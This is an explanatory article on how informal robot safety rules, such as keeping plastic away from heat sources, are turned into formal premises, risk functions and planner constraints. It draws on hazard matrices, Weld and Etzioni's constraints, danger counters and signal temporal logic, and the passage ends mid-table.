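# Conservative safety principles for autonomous systems: turning informal rules into checkable constraints and estimating their risk values

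## What is a conservative safety principle, and why would a robot need one?

A conservative safety principle is a general rule, such as "keep plastic away from heat sources", that a robot follows even when the danger may turn out to be absent. Philipp Ertle, Holger Voos and Dirk Söffker, engineers at the universities of Ravensburg-Weingarten and Duisburg-Essen in Germany, developed the idea between 2009 and 2013 for service robots, which fetch, carry and tidy in people's homes. A manufacturer cannot know what objects the robot will encounter in each home, but a general principle lets the robot recognise dangers that no engineer described to it individually. To choose between actions, the robot also needs a number for how bad each danger is, which has proved harder to obtain than the rule itself.

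### A plastic bowl on a flat surface

*Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* (Ertle, 2013) describes a user asking a domestic robot to take the dishes to the kitchen sink. The robot looks for a place nearby to set them down and chooses a ceramic hob because it is flat and empty. One of the dishes is a plastic salad bowl, and a cooking zone under the glass is still hot. The plastic may give off toxic vapour or catch fire, and at worst the house burns with people in it.

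No part of the robot has failed. In *Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*, Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues found that the standard terms for faults fit such cases badly. A broken temperature sensor is a defect. If the specification required the programmers to deal with hot surfaces and they did not, that is a malfunction. But if the robot never had a temperature sensor and its specification leaves out hobs, it is working exactly as specified.

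Ertle and colleagues concluded that if a robot's hardware and software are assumed to be faultless, it can create a hazard only because it lacks knowledge of what is dangerous, and the only way to make it safer is to supply more of that knowledge. This conclusion is more general than that of a traditional analyst, who would call the specification incomplete and add a line to it. They also accepted that if nobody can make the knowledge complete, the evidence that such a robot is safe has to come from experience.

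Robot-safety researchers had mostly studied collisions. They padded robot arms, put springs in the joints, slowed the machine down near people and borrowed a measure of head injury from car crash tests. In nearly all of that work, the robot itself supplies the energy that hurts someone. Ertle, following the safety engineer Clifton Ericson, holds that a hazard requires a source of energy, a trigger and a target, so an engineer can remove the hazard by removing any one of them. In the kitchen, the hob is the source of energy, the robot is the trigger because it brings the bowl, and the household is the target, so even a robot too light and weak to bruise anybody can trigger harm.

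### The vocabulary of risk

The robot's *planner* is the part that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, here the dishes beside the sink. It searches through *situations*. A situation, which researchers also call a state, is the robot's internal description of itself and its surroundings at one moment: "bowl in the gripper, hob free" is one, and "bowl on the hob, gripper empty" is the next. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a plastic bowl beside a hot plate. The *likelihood* is the probability that the hazard ends in an accident, given the situation. The *severity* is how bad that accident would be, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 for the worst accident under consideration. Multiplying the two gives the *risk value*:

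risk value = likelihood × severity

Suppose, using invented figures, that a bowl on a warm plate has a likelihood of 0.4 of giving off vapour, with a severity of 0.2, and a likelihood of 0.02 of starting a fire, with a severity of 1. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a risk value of 0.08 for the vapour and 0.02 for the fire. The vapour is rated four times as risky, although only the fire can destroy the house. Someone who finds that ranking absurd has to lower the severity of the vapour or give up plain multiplication. Either choice puts a judgement about what matters into the risk values before the robot acts.

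In *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Voos and Ertle assign risk values to situations rather than to actions. The same action can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. For example, setting down a bowl is harmless on the worktop but dangerous on the hob. A dangerous action is therefore one that leads to a dangerous situation.

A robot can misjudge a situation in two ways. It raises a *false alarm* when it judges a safe situation dangerous, such as when it refuses to use a cold hob. It *misses a hazard* when it judges a dangerous situation safe, such as when it leaves the bowl on a hot plate because the indicator lamp has burnt out. The missed hazard may start a fire that destroys the house, while the false alarm only means a short trip to the worktop.

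### Why engineers cannot list the hazards in advance

Before an aircraft or car goes into service, its makers list what could go wrong, estimate each risk, and remove or reduce the risks they cannot accept. Voos and Ertle call such measures passive because engineers apply them during development. The method suits a factory robot that works only with a car chassis and a rack of screws and follows a programmed path between them.

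A kitchen contains too many combinations to examine one by one. Suppose the robot can pick up 100 different things and put each of them next to any of 200 others. That makes 20,000 pairs, even without considering how hot the things are, how close together they are or how long they stay there. The number grows whenever the household buys something new, such as an air fryer.

A longer list would not solve the problem, because designers give a machine autonomy precisely where they cannot foresee the situations it will meet. Ertle and colleagues raised this objection to a proposal to certify autonomous systems by working through possible future scenarios, asking why a system would need autonomy if engineers could analyse its environment completely. Scenario analysis is still useful, because even a partial list covers common dangers, and the group itself wanted to keep the traditional methods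 as a supplement. But the objection holds against treating the list as complete, and it is stronger for a robot that learns, because learning changes the robot after engineers have analysed it.

Voos and Ertle therefore proposed adding active measures, which work while the robot is operating. *Development of Safe Autonomous Mobile Service Robots using an Active Integrated Approach* (Ertle, Voos and Söffker, 2010) describes a robot that predicts the situations its possible actions would lead to, checks each one for hazards and computes a risk value. The planner then uses only plans in which the risk of every situation stays below an accepted level. Engineers give the robot their general knowledge of what is dangerous, whereas before they would have built a separate protective mechanism for each danger.

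Someone must still anticipate the danger of plastic near heat before the robot goes to work, but they no longer have to anticipate each case, such as a particular bowl on a particular hob. This saves a lot of work if a few dozen kinds of hazard cover most of the 20,000 pairs. Whether they do is an empirical question that we have not yet answered. The robot must also recognise the bowl as a bowl. In their planning work, Ertle and colleagues assumed that perception works without faults and that the robot's picture of its surroundings is complete, and they admitted that neither assumption is trivial.

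### General rules and conservative rules

Ertle's wording of the kitchen rule is "Never put something burnable too close to a potential heat source". Two separate choices went into it.

"Burnable" and "heat source" are *attributes*, properties that many objects share. A principle is *general* when it refers to attributes instead of specific objects. The kitchen rule covers the salad bowl without naming it. It also covers the wooden chopping board, and a toaster the household gets a year after the robot, provided the robot has been told that a toaster is a heat source.

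The word "potential" makes the principle conservative. Ertle considers having the robot measure the plate's temperature, read the knob positions or watch the heat indicator lamp, but suggests that a cruder assumption may be more reliable, that a hot plate is always potentially hot. A principle is *conservative* when its author prefers false alarms to missed hazards. Ertle and colleagues concede that plastic near a heat source is not always dangerous, but a robot that acts as if it were will keep the kitchen safe. An engineer who knows of a harmless exception can add it later.

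Voos and Ertle treat missing information the same way in their other example, a robot that fetches medicine. The goal of delivering a drug has a large risk value by default, which drops to small only after the vision system has identified the right yellow box with high confidence.

A rule can be conservative or general without being both. "Keep the salad bowl off the hob, hot or cold" is conservative enough that it will often stop the robot unnecessarily, but it protects only that bowl and not the chopping board. "Keep plastic away from any surface whose sensor reads above 60 °C" covers every plastic object in the house, so it is general. It isn't conservative, because it misses the hazard when the sensor sticks or when someone switches the plate on after the robot has left the bowl there.

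The same distinction applies to an automated car's following distance. "Leave room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes as drivers usually brake" is general because it applies to every vehicle on the road, but it is not conservative because the car may hit a vehicle that brakes harder. Requiring room to stop however hard the vehicle ahead can brake makes the rule conservative as well, but the car must then keep a longer gap on every journey.

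Let D be the set of situations that are dangerous in some respect, and let A be the set of situations to which a rule applies. False alarms are the members of A outside D, and missed hazards are the members of D outside A. A rule is perfectly conservative if A contains all of D. Its generality depends only on whether its author describes A by attributes or by a list of names, which doesn't determine whether A contains all of D.

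A perfectly conservative safety rule is easy to write. If it applies to every situation, it misses no hazard, but a robot that obeys it never moves. Even a robot that stays still may do harm. Ertle imagines one that halts in a narrow passage because it rates the risk of a collision too high, and so blocks the evacuation route of a department store. Halting is conservative about collisions but overlooks the hazard of a blocked route in a fire. A rule is therefore conservative only with respect to a particular danger, and a robot facing two dangers at once has to weigh them. It can't do this if it can only label situations "safe" or "unsafe", which is the main reason for wanting risk values.

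### From Asimov to risk assessment on board

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. In the 1990s computer scientists began to treat the laws as a research problem. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, examined their implications for information technology. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how to formalise "harm" and gave a planner constraints that override its orders. They illustrated the problem with a construction robot, similar to the kitchen robot, that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

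Ladkin (2010) remarked in *Securing the Interface* that anyone looking for behavioural-safety principles for robots would still find Asimov's laws, as they would have forty years earlier. This gave somewhat too little credit to work on related machines. In 1991 Klein had described a "safety bag" for a railway station, in which one program proposed routes for rolling stock and a second vetoed the hazardous ones. Fox and Das, who worked on medical decision systems, argued in 2000 for separating general safety knowledge from knowledge of a particular field, so that one protocol might serve hospitals, trains and robots. Their scheme already contained the idea of a general safety principle, but in Ertle's assessment it still classified everything as either safe or not safe and left unclear how to decide which.

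Graded risk came into the field with a robotic excavator, the case study in Seward, Agate and Pace (2007), *Safe and effective navigation of autonomous robots in hazardous environments*. Seward's group had modelled the excavator's dangers with fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. One tree was used to estimate the probability of toppling from factors such as ground tilt, speed and sudden rotation. The excavator's software multiplied the probability of an accident by its severity and balanced the result against the benefit of the task. Ertle thought the fault trees useful but too closely tied to particular movements. For example, a fault tree for toppling doesn't help a robot assess the risk of putting down a bowl.

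Wardziński, a Polish researcher on vehicle safety, supplied the framework that Ertle's group adopted. His *The Role of Situation Awareness in Assuring Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2006) argued that a vehicle must understand its surroundings before it can judge their risk. His *Safety assurance strategies for autonomous vehicles* (2008) compared two strategies. Engineers can identify hazardous sequences of events in advance and design a barrier against each, or they can build a system that assesses the risk of its possible actions as it operates and selects the safest. He called the second strategy *dynamic risk assessment*. In his view, when several hazards coincide, barriers may rule out every available action and leave the vehicle stuck in a dangerous position.

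Voos and Ertle applied this to service robots in 2009. The 2010 papers added the safety principles, each with a condition that detects a hazard and a formula that quantifies it. Ertle's 2013 dissertation added a procedure for writing the principles and an experiment on a real robot. Work on the underlying problem continues in Ingle and Kim's *Seeing Danger Before Moving*, presented in July 2026, which uses cameras and sensors in the surroundings to observe smoke, heat or flooding so that a robot can anticipate the risk before entering the area.

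### From the rule to a working robot

Before a robot can use the kitchen rule, someone must write it in a form that a machine can check. People understand "burnable", "heat source" and "too close" well enough, but a robot needs each term defined by something it can sense or look up.

Voos and Ertle expected that strictly calculating risk as likelihood times severity would take enormous experimental and statistical effort. They also pointed out that people manage without such a calculation. Anyone about to touch an unfamiliar stove would call the risk at least medium but couldn't give a precise figure. A robot's planner still needs some figure to choose between two routes across the kitchen.

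The last task is to keep the robot useful. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, Weiss and Trapp (2019) warn that established static safety methods require worst-case assumptions so strict that designers cannot develop autonomous systems at a reasonable cost. The kitchen rule has the same problem on a small scale, because it forbids the robot to put a frying pan with a plastic handle on the hob, where the pan belongs.

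## How is an informal safety rule turned into a general formal one?

Before a robot can obey "keep plastic away from heat sources", an engineer must supply a test for whether the rule applies and a formula for how dangerous the situation is when it does. Ertle derives both from a systematic search through pairs of objects. The engineer finds the pairs that are dangerous together, works out why, and writes a rule about the cause of the danger rather than the particular objects.

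People have to do this work before switching the robot on. A robot that learned about danger only from experience would have to get into dangerous situations first, and its maker might struggle to inspect what it had learned. Manufacturers must also declare that a robot conforms to the relevant standards, which usually means documenting each step of the analysis.

### The hazard matrix

The engineer lists every object the robot may pick up and every object it may find nearby. The first list forms the columns of a table, which Ertle calls a hazard matrix, and the second forms the rows. Each cell stands for one pair of objects, such as a salad bowl and a hob. The matrix leaves out pairs in which the robot can grasp neither object, since the robot does not become responsible for them.

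Every cell starts out marked "dangerous". The engineer removes the mark only after looking for a hazardous interaction and finding none. A forgotten pair therefore stays marked, which can cause a false alarm but not a missed hazard. If the cells had started empty, a forgotten pair would have counted as safe. The method does not protect against an engineer who examines a pair and wrongly clears it.

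Ertle's sample matrix pairs each of nine graspable objects with each of fifteen nearby ones, including a person and an animal. About thirty of the 135 cells remain marked. The kitchen stove is marked for all nine graspable objects, even the plate and the fork.

*Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) describes the same choice of starting point for risk models in general. A designer can treat states as safe until analysis shows that they are dangerous, or treat everything as dangerous and widen the safe set step by step. Gleirscher uses the first approach because the second can be too restrictive. That objection is weaker for a hazard matrix, which engineers fill in during design. An unnecessary mark adds some analysis, but it restricts the robot only if it is still there when they finish.

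The main difficulty is size, since each of the kitchen's 20,000 pairs needs its own cell. Ertle suggests sorting the objects into categories and checking one category against another. With ten categories of graspable objects and twenty of the others, the engineer would have 200 blocks to examine. This works only if the objects in a category are alike in whatever makes them dangerous. If "cutlery" includes a plastic picnic fork, an engineer thinking of steel may clear the whole block of cutlery and hobs, even though the plastic fork would melt.

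Checking pairs one at a time also helps when a language model does the checking. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which objects in a scene would be unsafe near the object a robot was holding, and compared its answers with a reference set of more than 50 constraints. When they asked for all the constraints at once, the model found 78% of them, and only 29% of its proposals were correct. When they asked about one object and one spatial relation at a time, it found 99%, and 60% of its proposals were correct. They had adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data, so results might be worse in new scenes.

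Their questions also separate cases that share one cell in Ertle's matrix. For example, a cup of water is dangerous above a laptop, and a lit candle is dangerous below a balloon. An engineer who uses the matrix has to work out these spatial relations later, when describing each hazard.

### From a dangerous pair to its cause

For each mark that remains, the engineer fills in a worksheet with the two objects, a description of the danger, the possible accident and its cause. The salad bowl and the hob need two entries, one for toxic vapour and one for fire, because plastic can give off vapour without catching fire. The watering can and the power plug need four, for electric shock, a short circuit, corroded contacts and hydrogen production.

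To find the cause, the engineer asks which property would have to change for the hazard to disappear. A metal salad bowl does not melt or burn on a hot plate, so the hazard comes from the plastic rather than from the object being a bowl. The engineer then asks the same question about the hob and arrives at the attribute "strong heat source". Ertle's worksheet gives the cause of the vapour as "plastic material too close to a strong heat source". If no attribute explains a hazard well, the engineer can write a principle that names the object itself.

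The engineer then roughly scores each hazard to decide which ones need a principle. Ertle rates the vapour as fairly likely (8 points) and its consequence as permanent injury (100 points). The fire is unlikely (4 points) but may kill people (1,000 points). Multiplying likelihood by consequence gives 800 for the vapour and 4,000 for the fire. On this scale, scores above 1,000 are unacceptable and those from 101 to 1,000 are undesirable, so both hazards need a principle.

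These points are useful only for ranking hazards. Events at the highest likelihood level (probability above 85%) get 16 times as many points as events at the lowest (below 0.01%), but they are at least 8,500 times as likely. The scale therefore exaggerates the risk of rare accidents relative to common ones. That suits a conservative first sorting, but a planner needs risk values that reflect the actual likelihoods.

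### The premise and the risk function

In his dissertation, Ertle writes the two parts of a safety principle as follows, slightly simplified here:

(attribute of grasped object) AND (attribute of nearby object) → risk_i

risk_i = f_acc(C_q, Z_q) · f_sev(C_r, Z_r)

The first line contains the premise. Either bracket may hold several attributes joined by "or". The letter i is the principle's number, since a robot will have many principles. The arrow means "if the left side is true, compute the right side". The second line is the risk function, which multiplies likelihood by severity, as in the definition of a risk value.

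C is the set of information channels, the quantities the robot measures or derives from its measurements. Z is the set of parameters, which engineers fix beforehand or the robot learns. The subscript q marks the members of each set that are relevant to likelihood, and r marks those relevant to severity.

| Symbol | Meaning | For plastic near heat, with fire as the accident |
|---|---|---|
| f_acc | Function that returns the likelihood of the accident | A curve that falls as distance grows |
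| C_q | Observations that affect the likelihood | Distance between the plastic object and the heat source |
| Z_q | Parameters that affect the likelihood | The numbers that fix the shape of the curve |
| f_sev | Function that returns the severity | A constant, 1 |
| C_r | Observations that affect the severity | None |
| Z_r | Parameters that affect the severity | The robot's intended use in a home, where a fire can kill |

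Suppose the robot is considering putting the salad bowl down 5 cm from the cooking zone. The bowl has the attribute "plastic" and the zone has the attribute "strong heat source", so the premise is true. The robot takes the distance from its description of the planned situation, reads the likelihood for 5 cm off the curve, which is determined by experts' estimates, and multiplies it by 1. If the bowl were steel, the premise would be false and the robot would compute nothing under this principle. A steel bowl full of hot soup could still scald someone, but a different principle would have to detect that risk.

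Vapour and fire have the same premise but need separate risk functions, because they occur under different conditions and cause different harm. Ertle allows a risk function to use almost any method, including a fault tree or a neural network. The simplest is a step function, which returns a constant value inside a chosen distance and zero outside it. An ordinary ban, such as "no plastic within 15 cm", is therefore a special case of a safety principle.

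The form also fits an automated car's following distance, even though it involves no grasping. The premise becomes "this car is moving AND another vehicle is ahead in its lane". C_q contains the gap and the two speeds, and Z_q contains the braking strengths the engineer assumes for the two vehicles. Both premises describe a single situation. A rule about the order of actions, such as "switch off the hob before leaving the kitchen", is easier to write in temporal logic.

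### Choosing what the robot measures

An engineer could try to model the kitchen hazard exactly. Ertle gives the formula for heat radiation between two bodies, which depends on the fourth powers of their temperatures, how well each surface emits heat, their shapes, and the angle between them. Polypropylene, a common plastic for bowls, melts at about 130 °C and ignites on its own at about 350 °C. A robot with all this information could predict fairly well what would happen to the bowl.

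However, each extra quantity is another thing the robot can get wrong. If three readings are each correct 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are correct only about 86% of the time. Ertle therefore prefers a cruder rule that needs fewer readings.

To choose between sets of inputs, he scores each for effort, reliability and coverage. Effort runs from 0 for information that the robot already has to 3 for an unreasonable amount of work, such as fitting new hardware. Reliability runs from 0 to 3, and a set of inputs is only as reliable as its weakest member. Coverage runs from 0 to 4 and rates how completely the inputs describe the way the accident happens. Reliability and coverage raise the total score, while effort lowers it. For the likelihood of vapour or fire, Ertle compares four sets:

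| Inputs | Weakest reliability | Coverage | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, hob assumed hot | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Distance, hob assumed hot, exposure time | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Distance, measured temperature, exposure time | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Spatial relation such as "on" or "close to", state of the heat source, measured temperature | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The set with the best coverage ranks below one that does not measure heat. Reading the knobs or the indicator lamp scores only 1 for reliability. An infrared sensor scores 3 but takes the most effort. Assuming that the hob is hot also scores 3 and takes little effort.

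The assumption also covers a hob that someone switches on later, a change that even a perfect thermometer could not measure in advance. Ertle points out that, for the same reason, it is sensible not to leave plastic toys on a cold stove or in an unlit fireplace.

Ertle makes a similar choice for severity, basing it on the robot's intended use (which scores 15) rather than on a count of the people nearby (which scores 7). A household robot therefore treats every fire as potentially fatal, even when the house is empty.

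Such assumptions score well partly because the scoring hardly penalises false alarms. Ertle admits that treating every hob as hot will cause many false alarms, yet an input set that describes the hazard adequately but inexactly scores only one level of coverage below an exact one. The scores are also his own judgements, given as an example, and he did not test them against how well robots performed with the different inputs. They are a reason to start with the crude rule, but they don't measure how often it would stop a robot from doing something useful.

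### When a principle is too broad or too narrow

Generalising from one salad bowl to all plastic objects is an inductive step, so it is not guaranteed to be correct. The robot then applies the principle deductively. If one object is plastic and another is a strong heat source, it concludes that a hazard exists. This deduction is valid, but its conclusion can still be wrong if the generalisation is wrong.

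The principle is too broad for a heat-proof plastic spatula, which is safe to use in a hot pan but has the attribute "plastic", so the robot raises a false alarm. It is too narrow for a wooden chopping board. Ertle's informal rule covers the board with the word "burnable", but his formal version uses the attribute "plastic" instead, so the robot would miss the hazard.

The engineer can find this gap in the hazard matrix, where the cell for the cutting board and the stove is still marked. Ertle's procedure requires the engineer to check whether an existing principle covers each new case and, if none does, to extend one or write another. The engineer could change the premise to "(plastic OR wood) AND strong heat source". But wood chars instead of melting, so a separate principle with its own risk function may be more accurate.

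For the spatula, the engineer can instead narrow the rule, either by adding an exception, so that the premise reads "plastic AND NOT heat-proof AND strong heat source", or by replacing "plastic" with finer attributes, such as "thermoplastic" for plastics that soften when heated. For a frying pan with a plastic handle, the engineer can assign "plastic" only to the handle. The robot can then measure the distance from the handle to the hot zone and put the pan where it belongs.

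These repairs can introduce different mistakes. Adding "OR wood" can only enlarge A, the set of situations to which the rule applies, so it may cause false alarms but cannot cause missed hazards. Adding "AND NOT heat-proof" can only shrink A, so it cannot cause false alarms, but every dangerous situation it removes from A becomes a missed hazard unless another principle covers it. An engineer therefore needs stronger evidence to add an exception than to extend the rule.

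An exception that is reasonable for one type of accident can be unsafe for another. An engineer who reads that polypropylene ignites at 350 °C might exempt polypropylene bowls from the principle near any surface that stays below 300 °C. The exemption may be justified for fire, but the bowl melts at 130 °C, and Ertle's worksheet associates melting with toxic vapour. If the same premise is used for both accidents, the exception also removes the protection against vapour. The engineer should attach the exception only to the principle for fire.

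Using attributes can also remove the hazard matrix's cautious default, which treats any pair that nobody has examined as dangerous. An object that nobody has labelled has no attributes, so the premise of the formal principle is false and the robot raises no alarm. The engineer can restore the default by giving every unknown object the attributes "plastic" and "strong heat source" until someone removes them, but the robot would then refuse many harmless tasks in a newly furnished kitchen.

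Despite these problems, an explicit premise makes it much easier to decide which rules apply. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept 93 safety rules as plain sentences and trained a model to select the relevant ones given a task and a scene description. They trained it on 50 tabletop scenes and tested it on 150 tasks in 50 new ones. It found 37% of the applicable rules, and 40% of the rules it selected were applicable. It chose exactly the right set for fewer than 3% of the tasks. A method that selected the rules closest in meaning to the task found only 24% of the applicable ones.

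Besides the selector, Wu and colleagues used a second model to inspect each plan before the robot carried it out. Their results don't show how well formal premises would have worked in the same scenes. A robot with formal premises would not have to guess whether a rule was relevant, but it would still have to recognise the objects and have the right attributes for them. If it made a mistake, an engineer could trace the mistake to a particular label or premise and correct that label or premise.

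### Risk Structures

A safety principle assigns a number to one situation but does not specify what would end the danger or whether ending it would create another. *RiskStructures* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and Woodcock, 2021) includes this information in an algebra, a set of mathematical objects with exact rules for combining them.

Its basic unit is the *risk factor*, which can be inactive, active or mitigated. In the plastic bowl example, the factor "plastic near heat" is inactive while the bowl is in the cupboard and becomes active when the robot puts it beside a hot plate. If someone cuts the power to the hob and the plate cools, the factor is mitigated, even though the bowl is still beside the plate. Once the robot removes the bowl, the factor is inactive again. Each factor also has a severity interval, from the least to the worst harm expected, whereas Ertle uses a single value.

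Engineers collect the factors in a table that resembles a hazard matrix, but its rows list situations and its columns list the robot's actions and the factors linked to them. For each cell, they ask why the factor might become active, what accident could follow, how the robot could prevent it and which other factors it would affect. The table can therefore include hazards that involve no pair of objects, such as an airbag that fails to open.

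The engineers then write constraints between factors. In one example from Gleirscher and colleagues, a robot's wet gripper becomes slippery. The robot can grip an object harder to avoid dropping it, but too much pressure may damage the object. In the model, "slippery" *requires* "wet", and limiting the pressure prevents the robot from dealing with the slippery gripper. The engineers state this conflict in advance in a risk structure, whereas a planner using Ertle's principles would find it only by predicting the result of each action and computing its risk.

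Constraints also reduce the number of states that engineers have to consider. A larger example with six factors and four phases for each had 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, and the constraints left 24. The reduction is safe only if the constraints are true. In a driving example, a collision *requires* a near-collision, which occurs when the nearest object on the car's planned path is closer than the safe braking distance. But a vehicle that hits the car from the side may never have been on that path. A constraint that wrongly rules out such a collision is as harmful as a wrong exception to a safety principle.

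Gleirscher and colleagues proved that the order in which engineers apply constraints or combine two risk structures does not affect the result. Two teams can therefore analyse the same machine separately and merge their work. Ertle's procedure has no such guarantee, so changing an attribute may mean checking old object pairs again. The proofs concern the model's consistency and do not reveal factors that both teams overlooked. Gleirscher and colleagues accept that safety is always relative to the set of known factors.

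The algebra is mainly qualitative and does not directly support actions with probabilistic outcomes, so it does not replace Ertle's risk function. *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) describes a software tool that helps address this limitation. The tool uses a risk model to generate parts of a probabilistic model of the machine. A separate program then verifies possible safety controllers and selects the best one.

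*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020) describes a factory example where the hazard is a person close to an active welder while the robot is working. The engineers express this hazard as a condition that is either true or false in each state, much like Ertle's premise. But the condition refers to the welder and robot in that workplace, while Ertle's "plastic AND strong heat source" can apply to objects the engineer has never seen. An engineer could combine the methods by using Ertle's attributes to define when a risk factor becomes active.

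## In what form can a planner check a safety rule?

A safety principle applies to one situation at a time, but a planner has to check whole sequences of actions before the robot moves, so the rule must be written in a formal language. The simplest version of the kitchen rule, for example, is "keep plastic at least 15 cm from a heat source", which sets a limit without a risk value. This wording leaves unclear whether the robot must move a bowl that somebody else left beside the hob, or whether carrying a bowl past the hob for one second breaks the rule. Writing the rule in a formal language settles such questions, but the answers depend on which language is used.

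### Constraints that a plan must not break

Weld and Etzioni gave their planner two kinds of constraint. The stricter kind, *dont-disturb*, forbids any action that would make a given statement false. In this form the kitchen rule is:

dont-disturb(NOT plastic(x) OR NOT heat-source(y) OR far-apart(x, y))

The letters x and y stand for any objects, so one line covers every pair in the house. But the language can express only true-or-false statements about objects, not measured distances. Some other part of the robot therefore has to apply the label "far-apart" when the distance is at least 15 cm, and the description of each action must list every label the action changes.

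The planner builds a plan by adding actions one at a time. Before it adds "put the bowl on the hob", it compares each effect of that action with each constraint and works out when they would clash. Here they clash if the bowl is plastic and the hob is a heat source. The planner then has four possible responses:

- It can *disavow* the clash if the bowl was already beside the hob at the start.
- It can *confront* the clash if the harmful effect depends on a condition. For example, sliding a tray towards the hob endangers the bowl only if the bowl is on the tray, so the planner first takes the bowl off.
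- It can *evade* the clash by making sure that the hob no longer counts as a heat source. Under Ertle's assumption that a hob is always potentially hot, it never can.
- Otherwise it must *refuse* the action and look for another place to put the bowl.

A dont-disturb constraint forbids only new violations. If somebody left the bowl beside the hob before the robot received its order, the robot does not have to move it. The definition compares every later situation with the first one, so the robot could even pick up the bowl and put it back beside the hob. This leniency is useful because a robot that does nothing obeys every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints can never contradict each other. Ordinary constraints require a statement to be true over some period, and no program can detect every contradiction among them.

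The weaker constraint, *restore*, requires only that the statement be true again when the plan ends. It suits cupboard doors and drawers. The planner first finds a safe way to carry out the user's order, then adds actions to clean up. It abandons any clean-up that proves impossible, because restore constraints rank below the order, while dont-disturb constraints rank above it. Since the first phase ignores tidiness, it may choose an action that leaves a permanent mess when another action would have left none. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, and they pointed out that a few actions can clean up most messes in a kitchen.

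Weld and Etzioni use constraints, which let a planner stop at the first plan that achieves the goal without breaking any of them. With a utility function, which scores every state of the world by how desirable it is, the planner would have to look for the best plan and, in the worst case, examine every plan. Weld and Etzioni also considered making the agent prove, in a general logic of time, that each action was harmless, but rejected this as computationally intractable.

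Constraints cannot express degrees of violation. A bowl 14 cm from the hob breaks the rule as much as a bowl on top of it. Weld and Etzioni left open whether a planner could handle trade-offs without computationally demanding decision-theoretic methods. They also assumed that the agent knows the initial state completely and that nothing else changes the world, which excludes cases such as a person switching on the hob.

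### Counting dangers

A counter adds a limited notion of degree. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, built a benchmark called DESPITE, on which even the language model that planned best produced dangerous plans for more than a quarter of the hard tasks. To check plans automatically, they extended classical planning, in which each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that change the world. Their extension is a whole number d, which starts at 0. Each dangerous action has a danger condition and an increment δ:

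d after the action = d before the action + δ, if the danger condition holds just before the action

If an action's condition holds, the action adds its increment to d. Otherwise d stays the same. In the kitchen, the action "put the bowl on the hob" could have the condition "the bowl is plastic and the hob is a heat source" and an increment of 1. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and the final value of d is at most d_max.

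DESPITE sets d_max to 0, so a plan fails if it triggers any danger. Setting d_max to 2 would allow two minor dangers. If worse dangers added more to d, it would become a rough severity score, but it still wouldn't account for how likely each danger is.

The formalism also allows negative increments for actions that reduce danger, such as cleaning up a spill. Suppose the robot puts the bowl on a hot plate, which raises d to 1, fetches a cloth, and then takes the bowl off, an action to which the designer has assigned an increment of −1. The final count is 0, so the plan passes even with d_max = 0. A plan that puts the bowl on the worktop from the start gets the same result, although in the first plan the plastic may have given off vapour while the robot was fetching the cloth.

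The final count thus leaves out any danger removed before the plan ends, just as restore leaves out a mess that has been cleaned up. That is reasonable for a wet floor, which endangers nobody once it is dry (provided nobody has already slipped), but wrong for a fire, which may do harm before it is put out. A designer can fix this by comparing d_max with the highest value that d reaches during the plan, or by never subtracting for dangers that may already have done harm.

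Zhang and colleagues attach danger to actions, whereas Voos and Ertle attach risk to situations. The difference matters when the robot puts the plastic bowl on a cold plate and then switches the plate on. If the only danger condition is attached to putting things down and requires a hot plate, the counter stays at 0. The engineer has to foresee that switching on the plate can also create the hazard. A rule about situations covers plastic on a hot plate whichever action came last.

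The formalism cannot represent continuous motion or uncertain outcomes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A danger condition could include the distance between the bowl and the hob, but the planner checks it only once per action. If the plan describes moving the bowl from the table to the sink as one action, the counter does not change when the gripper carries the bowl 5 cm above the hob on the way.

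### Rules about the whole path

Temporal logic can deal with such a movement because its formulas describe everything that happens along a path. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, explain two versions. *Linear temporal logic* starts from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", and combines them with operators for time, including "always", "eventually" and "until". The kitchen rule becomes:

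always (NOT plastic-near-heat)

A rule about order, such as "switch off the hob before leaving the kitchen", is just as short:

in-kitchen until hob-off

"Always" is stricter than dont-disturb. If the bowl is already 5 cm from the hob when the robot starts, every plan breaks the rule, including one that begins by moving the bowl to safety. The logic also has no variables like Weld and Etzioni's x and y, so the engineer must either write a formula for each pair of objects or have the robot's software check whether any plastic object is too close to any heat source. And "eventually" sets no deadline, so "whenever the plate is on, it is eventually off" permits a wait of any length.

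*Signal temporal logic* adds measured quantities and time limits. It can require the plate to be off within ten minutes, and it can state the 15 cm directly:

always (distance ≥ 0.15 m)

It also gives each path a score, called *robustness*, for how well the path obeys the formula. For a single comparison, the score is the amount to spare. As *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines it, the robustness of "v is at least ε" is v − ε, here the distance minus 0.15 m. For "always", the score is the smallest such value along the path. Suppose the robot carries the bowl past the hob and measures the distance once a second:

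| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Distance minus 0.15 (m) | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

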